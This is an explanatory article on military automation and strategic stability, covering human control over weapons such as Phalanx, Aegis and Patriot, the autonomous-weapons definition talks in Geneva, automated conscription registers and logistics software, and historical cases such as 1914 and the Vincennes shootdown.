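# Military automation and the strategic risks of reduced human involvement

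## What military automation and strategic stability mean

Military automation is the transfer of tasks in an armed force from people to machines. The tasks range from sorting call-up records and ordering spare parts to aiming and firing weapons, and machines took over many of them long before artificial intelligence became practical. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), the United States has had weapons with some autonomous function for eight decades, among them the AIM-9, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile first used in combat in 1958. Strategic stability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a condition in which no rival feels pressed to strike first or to widen a war it does not want. The two subjects are linked because machines react faster than people, and leaders in a crisis need time to find out what is happening before they respond.

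### One missile, step by step

In a hypothetical attack, a missile skims the sea at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, towards a warship that carries interceptor missiles. The ship's radar first detects the missile at 24 kilometres, which leaves 80 seconds until impact. These figures are round numbers chosen to simplify the arithmetic and do not describe a real system.

Detection is automated. The radar sends out pulses, and a computer joins the echoes from successive sweeps into a track with a position, height, speed and course. Engineers influence this step beforehand by setting the threshold below which the computer discards an echo as a wave or a bird.

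Next, the computer tries to identify the craft by comparing its track with stored profiles and sending a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft would answer automatically. An officer with several minutes can also check flight schedules or call the unknown craft by radio, but one with only seconds mostly reads the label the software has put on the screen. Suppose detection and identification together take 10 seconds.

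Then someone or something has to decide whether to fire. The interceptor should meet the missile at least 6 kilometres from the ship, and it needs 10 seconds to fly that far. The missile reaches the 6-kilometre mark 60 seconds after detection, so the interceptor must launch by the 50th second. Ten seconds have already passed, which leaves 40 seconds of decision time, the interval between a warning and the last moment when a response is still possible. If the missile flies twice as fast, it reaches the mark after 30 seconds, the interceptor must launch by the 20th second, and the decision time is 10 seconds. Doubling the missile's speed cuts the decision time to a quarter because the radar and the interceptor still take as long as before.

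Action is again mostly mechanical. The launcher fires and the interceptor steers by radar echoes, while the crew can at most send a command to abort. The computer then assesses the result by checking whether the missile's track has broken up. If it has not, the slower missile is now 20 seconds from the hull and the decision starts over. People carry out a second assessment over hours or days, using the recordings to establish what the object was, who launched it and whether the launch was intentional.

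### Where the person stands

A function is fully automated if, once someone has switched the system on, it runs from input to effect without human action. On this ship, detection and the interceptor's flight are both fully automated. The whole chain is fully automated only if the decision to fire is too.

At that step an officer can have one of three positions. With a human in the loop, the computer recommends firing, but the system fires only if the officer approves. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while the officer watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the officer can neither approve the launch nor stop it in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches these positions to the American categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Sometimes the positions differ only in how much time the officer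 has. A supervisor who needs 12 seconds to read the screen and reach the stop button is on the loop against the slower missile but out of it against the faster one, which leaves her 10 seconds.

Software can also shape a decision that a person formally makes. A program that ranks targets or recommends a shot for an officer to approve is called a decision-support system. The officer remains in the loop no matter how closely they follow its advice.

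People still make many of the decisions in a fully automated missile defence. Before a missile appears, they define what counts as hostile, set the sector where that rule applies, limit the number of shots and choose when to switch the system on. A naval close-in gun in automatic mode works within limits like these. But people no longer decide whether to fire in each particular case. A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) that the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where.

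Diplomats have tried to write down these remaining choices. A United Nations group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) has met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft of the group's working document, *Rolling text* (2025), lists limits that people should set on such a weapon: the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements. It adds that the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. The experts also provisionally agreed that a weapon still counts as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets, so the same weapon can involve human choice at one point in the chain and autonomy at another.

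### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers often place machines on a scale from automatic to automated to autonomous. An automatic device gives one fixed response to one trigger, as a landmine does when someone steps on it. An automated system applies preset rules to several inputs, as the ship's computer does with speeds, heights and unanswered radio queries. An autonomous system has a goal and works out how to achieve it. A drone ordered to find armoured vehicles in a district, for example, plans its own search and chooses among the vehicles it finds. Someone who knows the rules can predict what the ship's computer will do with a given track, but can predict only the range of the drone's behaviour and hardly each move. The boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and they do not depend on whether a system uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*,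 a scholarly article, contrasts rule-based software, which follows long tables of if-then instructions, with machine learning, which draws its answers from patterns in data. A system can use machine learning to recognise images and follow fixed rules in every other step.

Governments mostly use a different definition. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* traces the most common one to a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. The 2023 version counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, and it does not require intelligence or learning. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch also hold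 it. They point out that it covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on enemy radars, and even landmines. The Pentagon's definition therefore counts a landmine as an autonomous weapon, although an engineer would call it merely automatic.

The rival approach defines autonomy more narrowly. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose this definition so that it could make the declaration. The ministry softened the wording in 2022. That year the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard proposed a definition under which an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and may also be able to change its own rules. Lundgren and Wood argue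 that no force could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so accepting the definition would mean deciding in advance that autonomous weapons are unlawful. They also think the standard definition is too broad, since a chatbot that picks foreign internet users and sends them propaganda might qualify. They propose keeping a broad base definition and narrowing it for each purpose. The broad definition is more useful for studying crises and escalation because it identifies weapons that can detect a target and fire without a person acting in between, whatever software they contain.

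The dispute over the definition matters because the definition would set the scope of any treaty. Sari (2026) quotes the wording from the chair of the Geneva group, which describes a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the human who operates the system. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session of 31 August, the American delegate asks for the definition to include lethality. The French delegate objects that humanitarian law does not define lethality and that the category should also include weapons for destroying objects. France could accept a broad description because it left open which systems a later instrument would ban or restrict. Türkiye would accept the paragraph only if it fully exempted systems for which military personnel have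 themselves determined the specific target or group of targets.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the convention's 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text on the night of 4–5 September. The American request influenced the definition, which according to Lundgren and Wood now covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". But shortly before the adoption, the chair gave his own interpretation for the record. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session, he said that a system's capability counts, not its purpose or primary function. On that interpretation, an interceptor is not exempt merely because its makers meant it for missiles. Lundgren and Wood still consider this far too broad, since debris from a destroyed missile can kill people on the ground.

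The chair also explained the exemption for human-chosen targets. A system falls outside the definition if officers have identified the particular enemy formation it attacks, and inside if they have named only a category and the system determines which objects in it to attack. An older American weapon could fall on either side, depending on how it was used. CNAS describes an army missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles that human operators had selected. Each submunition would then find and attack one armoured vehicle by itself. On the chair's reading, that use would seem to be exempt, but the same submunitions would count as autonomous weapons if they were released over a district where officers merely expected tanks.

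States disagree about what should follow from the wording. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting that September, the Russian delegate sees no convincing case for new restrictions, and the Austrian delegate calls the result well below expectations and demands treaty negotiations. In November the member states gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

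### Why armed forces automate

Officials most readily cite speed as the reason to automate. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, spoke of operating at "machine speed", which in practice means acting again before the opponent has finished reacting to the last move. Officers have even less time for each threat when many arrive at once. If 20 missiles approach a ship together, an officer with 40 seconds to respond has two seconds for each.

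Militaries also automate to save money and because they are short of people, and in peacetime these reasons probably matter as much as the others. A post staffed day and night needs more than four people working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for leave and illness. A remotely flown drone occupies a pilot for its whole flight, but software that handles the flying lets one pilot supervise several drones. Commanders can also send machines where they would hesitate to send a crew, and keep them there longer. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions uncrewed bombers that could stay aloft for weeks with refuelling in the air, and uncrewed submarines that could stay at sea for years.

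The last motive for automation is to keep weapons working when communications are lost. If an enemy jams the radio link, a remotely flown drone is cut off from its operator, while a drone that can finish its task alone carries on. *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) lists the ability to operate in such conditions as a main military attraction of these weapons. Türkiye similarly argued in Geneva that systems must keep some autonomy to complete a mission or defend themselves under jamming or cyberattack.

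These motives call for different degrees of automation. A navy short of sailors can keep one officer on the loop for several systems, but a drone beyond radio contact has nobody on the loop, because an order to stop cannot reach it. Militaries also have reasons to limit automation. The US military has trouble proving that systems containing AI are reliable enough for critical tasks, and in 2016 the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 because it would carry nuclear weapons.

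### Stability and the kinds of escalation

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that under strategic stability, two states that both wish to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even during a crisis. War is still possible, but only if at least one of them chooses it.

Between nuclear powers, strategic stability rests largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If a state has 150 warheads in silos at known positions and 50 on submarines at sea, an enemy who destroys every silo still faces the other 50. A surprise attack therefore gains little, and the defender can wait out a doubtful alarm. If the enemy learns to track the submarines, the defender can no longer count on those 50 warheads and may plan to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report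 an attack, before any warhead lands. Its leaders would then have to decide within the incoming missiles' flight time, minus the time needed to confirm the attack and carry out the launch. A government that wrongly believes its submarines are exposed will feel the same pressure.

Escalation is the widening of a conflict to new territory, heavier weapons or targets that both sides had so far spared. It can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. In the earlier example, the warship shot down a missile fired from a coastal battery. If its government then bombs the battery, knowing that the other side will treat a strike on its soil as a bigger war, the escalation is deliberate. Escalation is inadvertent when those who order an act do not foresee its effect on the other side. For example, the government might destroy a coastal radar to protect its ships, but if the radar also feeds the rival's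 nuclear early warning system, the rival might take the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. Accidental escalation results from an error or malfunction rather than a decision to act, as when a software fault labels the rival's patrol aircraft a missile and an interceptor shoots it down, killing the crew.

An automated response is a military action that a preset rule or a model triggers when sensors report a given event. It can cause harm by accident or as the unforeseen effect of a deliberate choice. If a ship's software mislabels a rival's aircraft and fires on it, the shot is an accident. But the software may also work as intended, under a rule to fire on anything that flies low and fast towards the ship and does not answer. Officers chose that rule and switched it on without foreseeing that it would kill this aircraft's crew. The rival government has only the wreckage to go by, which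 looks the same after an accident, a badly chosen rule or a deliberate attack.

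## Automated personnel records, call-up, supply and maintenance

Armed forces automate far more administrative work than weapons fire. Software can call up a conscript, order a fuel pump or ground a fighter jet. Like the warship's defence, each of these functions has an input, a rule or model, an output and usually a task left for a person. Mistakes rarely kill anyone immediately, and people can often correct them. But these functions help determine how fast a state can field an army, and that speed affects strategic stability.

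### Russia's register of conscripts

Russian enlistment offices used to deliver each summons by hand, so men could avoid service by staying away from their registered addresses. In April 2023 Vladimir Putin signed a law that moved the summons online. According to The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026), a summons now counts as legally served seven days after it appears in a central register, even if the man has not seen it. If he fails to report, he automatically loses the right to travel abroad. After more than 20 days he also faces a driving ban and restrictions on loans and property deals. According to RuNews24's *Цифровой капкан* (2026), conscription has run all year since 2026, so a notice can arrive in any month.

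Dagens' *Putin blocks men from leaving Russia in desperate search for more soldiers* reports that the travel ban can appear in a man's account on the state services portal as soon as the system issues the notice, before he has missed any appointment and sooner than the law suggests. In the first known case of the further penalties, a conscript in the Kaliningrad region ignored a notice from November 2025. About 20 days later he could no longer drive or register a vehicle, a business or property. For a man who never opens the notice, the delay is about 27 days, presumably the same 20 days plus the seven before the notice counts as served.

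People act mainly at the start of this process. An enlistment office issues the summons and records whether the man came, and after that the rule depends only on a date and a status. Border guards enforce the result but cannot change it. At Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, officers told a 28-year-old that only a visit to his draft office would lift the ban. Belarusian guards see the same restrictions through a shared database. In April 2026 a Russian on the register could not fly out of Minsk, and lawyers called it the first such case.

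The procedure depends on the recorded status being correct. UNN's *In Russia, reservists have begun facing restrictions on leaving the country* describes a 24-year-old reservist from the Rostov region who obeyed a summons in November 2025 and had a mobilisation order pasted into his papers during the visit. The register still listed him as "Citizen failed to appear", so his enlistment office restricted his travel, and he found out at passport control. A person was formally in the loop because the office made the decision. But he had visited that same office, and checking its own papers should have revealed the mistake. Its staff may have trusted the register over their own evidence, a tendency known as automation bias.

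Nobody outside the Russian government can say how common such errors are. UNN cites figures from Go by Forest, a project that helps men avoid service. Of the 73 conscripts who contacted the project and tried to leave the country between 18 and 31 August 2026, 23 failed. Men in difficulty are probably more likely to ask for help, so the share among all conscripts who tried to leave may be lower. Meduza's *Russian men of draft age could be denied passports for foreign travel* (2026) reports that the Interior Ministry has proposed another check, which could let officials refuse a passport application from a man of draft age who has no military ID.

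### Automatic registration in the United States

The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, but men must still register in case the draft resumes. Roll Call's *Automatic draft registration recruiting tweaks included in NDAA* (2025) notes that a man who does not register commits a felony and risks as much as five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The Selective Service System's *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2026) reports that 14.9 million men aged 18 to 25 were registered at the end of 2025, a rate of 78.7 per cent, which leaves about four million unregistered.

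Congress responded by moving the duty to register from the man to the agency, in Section 535 of the annual defence law for fiscal 2026, which the president signed on 18 December 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025). Under the Selective Service System's *Fiscal Year 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026), other federal bodies would supply data, algorithms would match records belonging to the same man, and a separate process would handle exceptions. Once a man is entered in the register, the agency must notify him, ask him for any missing data and explain how he can have himself removed, according to Roll Call's *Selective Service System*. He would then have to act to get off the list if, for instance, the software had missed that he was on a student visa and therefore exempt.

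According to Beynon (2026), in *What to know about the automatic system to register young men*, 46 states and territories already register men automatically in some form, for example when they apply for a driving licence.

The national system, however, may not start on time. Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft eligible men to begin in December* (2026) reports that the agency sent its proposed rule to the White House on 30 March. The agency withdrew the rule on 23 July. Neither the agency nor the White House has given a reason. In *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration*, Hasbrouck (2026) suspects that the White House feared political damage from visible steps towards a draft during an unpopular war with Iran. He is a campaigner who went to prison in the 1980s for organising resistance to registration. El Cronista's *Automatic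 draft registration is set to start next month* found no replacement rule by November 2026. The law still takes effect on 18 December, and neither chamber's version of the next defence bill postpones it. Until there is a new rule, men must keep registering themselves.

The agency is unlikely to start on time. Hasbrouck points out that new registration forms need two public comment periods, one of 60 days and one of 30. If the agency had published no forms by November, it could not complete both comment periods before the deadline.

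Even with a working register, no one could be called up until Congress and the president authorised a draft. A lottery would then select men by year of birth, and the military would examine each man's fitness before he could claim a deferment or exemption. The Selective Service System's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) contains a clause that forbids the agency to spend any of the money on inducting people. Russia, by contrast, is already conscripting, so a wrong entry in its register has effects within days.

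### Screening records for promotion

Automation poses less risk in promotion, because a board of officers normally makes the choice. In the United States, the members read each candidate's file and vote. Before the vote, software can assess performance reports, postings, courses and disciplinary entries. A simple program applies fixed rules, such as a minimum time in rank. A learned model scores each file by comparing it with those that earlier boards favoured. The research institute RAND designed a prototype of such a model, the Personnel Records Scoring System, for the US Air Force.

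The effect of automated scoring depends on how the board uses the scores. Suppose 2,000 officers are eligible and the software sets aside the 500 weakest files to save time. The board then reviews only 1,500 officers, although its members sign the whole list. If past boards undervalued engineers, a model trained on their decisions will score engineers too low, and the board will not notice because it never opens the files set aside. It could guard against this with little extra work by reading a random 50 of the 500.

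### Ordering parts and predicting failures

Automatic reordering software subtracts each part that leaves the store and sends an order when the recorded stock falls to the reorder point, which equals expected use during the delivery time plus a reserve. If a squadron uses four valves a month, delivery takes three months and the reserve is five, the reorder point is 17. For some small purchases, the US Defense Logistics Agency, which buys spare parts for all the services, also lets software request quotes, compare them and award the contract without a human buyer. People still set the reserve and handle the larger orders.

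The formula fails when the record is wrong. Suppose the database shows 30 valves but the shelf holds only 10. After 10 withdrawals the shelf is empty, but the database still shows 20. Because 20 is above the reorder point, the software doesn't order more.

Predictive maintenance aims to replace a part shortly before it breaks, instead of after a failure or on a fixed schedule. A model uses sensor readings of vibration, temperature or oil to estimate the chance of failure and issue a warning. A maintenance officer then decides whether to remove the part. This decision is difficult because failures are rare. If 20 of a fleet's 1,000 pumps will fail in the next month, a model that catches 80 per cent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the healthy pumps gives 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones. About three out of four warnings would send a mechanic to a sound pump, and four pumps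 would still fail without warning.

American forces have been slow to adopt predictive maintenance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the services had made limited progress, although Pentagon policy had called for the practice for more than a decade. The services also did not consistently track whether it worked. Without consistent tracking, a commander cannot tell whether a model prevents breakdowns or merely uses up spare parts.

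The entire F-35 fighter fleet depends on such data. Its makers designed the aircraft around the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which combines maintenance records, spare parts and mission planning. Each important part has an electronic logbook with its history and remaining life. ALIS compares the logbooks with the rules for safe flight and marks each aircraft as fit to fly or not, but the squadron's leaders make the final decision.

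*Weapon System Sustainment* (GAO, 2020) found that missing and corrupt logbooks undermined ALIS, the F-35's logistics system. ALIS would signal that an aircraft should stay on the ground even when mechanics knew they had installed a sound part correctly. Squadron leaders sometimes accepted the risk and flew the aircraft anyway. One air force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and manual workarounds because of ALIS, roughly the working time of more than 20 people.

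A 2019 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors had delivered spare parts without usable logbooks, and that the resulting extra work had cost up to $303 million since 2015. The auditors also found that the department might have overpaid $10.6 million in performance bonuses because it relied on inflated and unverified figures for the hours that aircraft were available. The same kind of error can lead a war planner to believe that more aircraft are ready than the squadrons can launch.

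Tracking spare parts is also difficult. In 2023 the GAO reported that F-35 contractors had identified losses of more than a million spare parts since 2018, worth over $85 million, and that the programme office had reviewed fewer than 2 per cent of those losses. The Pentagon announced a successor to ALIS in 2020. New software may handle records better, but it cannot supply logbook entries that nobody made.

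Mechanics using ALIS had time to inspect the part themselves, so their overrides were often sensible. But a crew that has seen many false alarms may also override a correct one.

### A computer that takes the controls

Taking control from the pilot has clearly improved safety in one case, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on American F-16s in 2014 and later on the F-35. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they become disoriented, fixate on a target or black out in a hard turn. Auto GCAS uses the aircraft's position, speed and attitude and a digital terrain map to continually calculate the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape at that moment. When that path comes too close to the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override the system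 and regains full control once the danger has passed.

A simplified example shows why the computer can wait so long. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second descends about 180 metres every second. If the roll takes one second and the pull-up needs another 460 metres, the computer must act at about 640 metres above the ground, plus a safety margin. A pilot who took two seconds to notice the danger and react would need 360 metres more. The computer can therefore leave a conscious pilot in control until almost the last moment when a person could still recover the aircraft.

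The designers' first priority was that the system do no harm, their second that it not impede the pilot, and their third that it prevent collisions. Pilots who routinely fly low would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

By the early 2020s Lockheed Martin, which builds both aircraft, credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s and eleven pilots. This count deserves some caution because it comes from the manufacturer, and nobody can know whether each pilot would have recovered without the system. Some cases leave little doubt, however. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor radioed him to recover, and the computer pulled the aircraft out.

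This task is unusually suitable for automation because the ground does not move or deceive the sensors, and everyone agrees on what the computer should prevent. An unnecessary pull-up wastes a few seconds, whereas an unnecessary interceptor launch can kill the crew of an airliner. The record of Auto GCAS shows that human control is not always safer, but it is weak evidence for automating a decision to fire.

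### Faster call-up and the time for diplomacy

A state mobilises its army for war by calling up reservists, equipping them and moving them to where they would fight. This usually takes weeks, during which diplomats can still negotiate. How automation affects that interval depends on which states have automated.

Suppose one state needs 30 days to mobilise and its rival needs 25. If the first state begins, the rival can wait five days and still be ready at the same time. If the rival automates its call-up and needs only ten days, it can wait 20, which gives its leaders more time to find out what the other side intends. But if the first state also cuts its time to ten days, the rival must start at once to keep pace. A faster call-up therefore gives the state that would rather wait more time to decide, but it loses that time if the state that moves first speeds up too, and neither government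 can count on being the only one to automate.

Electronic registers remove only part of the delay in mobilisation. Russia announced a mobilisation of 300,000 reservists on 21 September 2022 and declared it complete at the end of October, while large numbers of men left the country. An electronic summons and a closed border would have helped the state find those men and keep them in the country, but it would still have had to train them and provide rifles and officers. Registers probably shorten the delay by days or weeks, which matters most for reservists who have served recently and whose equipment is ready.

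A register can also alarm a neighbour before anyone uses it. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) finds no urgent military need for another mass call-up in Russia, but explains how laws passed since 2022 would help the state carry one out. UNN, citing The Economist, reports that Putin intends to send another 300,000 to 400,000 men to Ukraine without announcing a new wave. A foreign intelligence service can observe the register and the travel bans, but these are consistent with either account. Year-round conscription adds to the uncertainty, since an unusual number of notices would stand out less than a public decree.

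Governments sometimes want rivals to see how quickly they can mobilize. The Selective Service System's strategic plan links its exercises to "deterrence through demonstrated mobilization capability". The idea is that an enemy will hesitate to attack an army it knows can grow quickly. But the same demonstration can add to first-strike pressure, because it shows the enemy that it may face a larger army if it waits.

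### The timetables of 1914

The start of the First World War is the standard example of mobilisation moving faster than diplomacy. After Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, Russia prepared to support the Serbs. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, favoured mobilising only against Austria-Hungary. Russia's generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one if Germany entered the war. The tsar approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and ordered it again the next day.

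Germany's plan left less room for such reversals. Germany faced enemies on two sides and meant to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russian army was ready. The route ran through Belgium, and German troops had to seize the railway junction at Liège within days of mobilising. German mobilisation therefore led almost directly to an invasion, whereas a Russian army could mobilise and wait behind its border. Once Russia had begun, each day of talks shortened the head start the German plan relied on. On 31 July Germany demanded that Russia stop mobilising, and on 1 August it mobilised and declared war on Russia.

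The historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that railway schedules had forced the war on statesmen who did not want it. On this view, the general staffs had used trains and sealed orders to build something close to an automated response, in which one state's mobilisation triggered the next. Stephen Van Evera's *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984) adds that several statesmen did not understand that mobilisation meant war. They thought they were sending a warning, and by the time they realised their mistake, they had set off the German plan. That would make the war largely a case of inadvertent escalation.

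Marc Trachtenberg disputed this in his winter 1990–91 article *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*. He argues that the leaders knew what mobilisation meant. On 29 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, warned Russia that further mobilisation would force Germany to mobilise too, and that a European war could then hardly be prevented. The next day Sazonov urged the tsar to go ahead because he already believed war was unavoidable. The order to mobilise thus resulted from a political judgement about the war, rather than causing the war as Taylor argues. Trachtenberg concludes that the governments chose to run a risk they understood and did not lose control.

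The events of 29 July support his view. The tsar stopped a general mobilisation within hours because he still hoped for peace, so the procedure did not run by itself. It is hard to call his renewed order an accident, because it came after a day of argument with ministers and generals who told him what was at stake.

Yet the schedules limited the leaders' choices more than Trachtenberg's conclusion might suggest. Sazonov wanted a measure that threatened only Austria-Hungary, but his generals had no good plan for one. The German emperor faced a similar problem on 1 August, when a telegram from London raised the hope that France would stay neutral. He told Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. A general from the army's railway section later insisted that the army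 could have done it. The staff had kept a separate plan for a main attack in the east until 1913, when Moltke let it lapse.

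## Weapons that fire without a further human decision

Navies have let computers fire a warship's last-defence guns since around 1980, because these guns have about five seconds to stop an incoming missile. The tsar had an evening to cancel a mobilisation, since reservists and trains take days to move. Larger air defence systems can also fire automatically, though crews usually keep that mode for the fastest threats. The record of these weapons is the best evidence on what happens when nobody approves each shot, although a person did approve the shot in two of the worst accidents.

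### How Phalanx engages a missile

Phalanx is an American naval gun with its own radars and computer. Its six barrels fire up to 75 rounds a second, but its range is only about 1.5 kilometres. The slower missile in the earlier example would cover that distance in five seconds.

A search radar detects moving objects near the ship, and the computer applies three tests to each. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, lists them: whether the object is approaching, whether it will hit the ship on its current path, and how fast it is moving. The gun engages only objects heading for the ship at a speed between two limits, which the crew can change. A shell that will pass astern fails the second test, and a slow helicopter should fail the third. The tests do not check who launched the object or whether anyone is on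 board. Larger systems also send the coded radio query from the earlier example, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but close-in guns rarely do.

If several objects qualify, the gun generally fires at the most imminent threat first. A second radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the computer shifts the aim until the two tracks meet. It then checks whether the target is still flying towards the ship. If so, the gun keeps firing; otherwise, the radar goes back to searching.

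The crew can be in the loop, meaning they must approve each engagement, or on the loop, meaning they supervise the weapon and can stop it. SIPRI assumes that crews of close-in guns are normally on the loop, but it found little public information on the rules that navies set.

In January 2024 the American destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx gun to destroy a Houthi missile about a mile away in the Red Sea. An accident in February 1991 had shown that the Phalanx could fire at the wrong target. During an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

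The ship version can also fire at fast boats, while the land version fires only at incoming projectiles. SIPRI attributes this to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or bystanders.

### The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot

Aegis connects a warship's radars, displays and missiles, and can engage aircraft more than 100 kilometres away. Its crew writes rules in advance that define a threat by features such as speed, height and direction. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four modes. In manual mode, an operator picks a target and fires. In two intermediate modes, the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act to launch. In the fourth mode, called Auto-Special, the ship fires at any tracked object that matches the rules unless someone stops it. The captain can also block all launches with a switch. According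 to SIPRI, crews use the fully automatic mode only in self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

Patriot is a land-based missile battery that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its operators can be in the loop or on the loop, depending on the type of threat and how soon it will arrive.

Both systems use IFF, but a reply can only prove that an aircraft is friendly. An aircraft that does not reply may be an enemy, an airliner without military equipment, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

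### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its programmers had based the classification criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide, which made the criteria so broad that a jet beginning its descent met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.

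The battery's crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. They had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the classification and the hit, which is consistent if that includes the interceptor's flight. The board concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was about to change. But the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

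A person was in the loop, but the crew had little evidence of their own to set against the label, which makes this a less clear case of automation bias than it looks. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at another battery and could not see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed a check before take-off but had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

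The American and British governments emphasised different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an American military news release, US Central Command blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame. The British account explains more, since a transponder can fail on any flight, and this failure led to an attack because the criteria were broad.

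The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The board also asked for closer coordination of airspace. By May 2004 the ministry was carrying out these recommendations.

SpaceNews reports that a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado's loss. The pilot fired at the radar and damaged it, but hurt nobody. The following week a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004), bringing the deaths to three.

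In Scharre's reconstruction of White's death, unlike in the Tornado case, nobody ordered the battery to fire. The computer reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready in case it threatened the battery. The system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, so on this account the officer's order to prepare was in effect the decision to fire.

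The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents. It called Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success", but wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. Ding (2024) doubts that better training or organisation within the army would have been enough. He traces the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software. The missile criteria fit his argument well, because programmers had set them years earlier and a crew could not correct them in the one minute it had.

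### USS Vincennes

Fifteen years earlier, people had made a similar mistake with better data. On 3 July 1988 the American Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the captain authorised the launch of two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

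According to SIPRI, Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately and displayed data showing that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a fighter descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the navy's investigation, compared the ship's recordings with the crew's recollections. The recordings showed a steady climb, although several people had reported a descent. One operator had also reported a military IFF code. The investigators thought he had probably left his query marker over the airport and picked up another aircraft.

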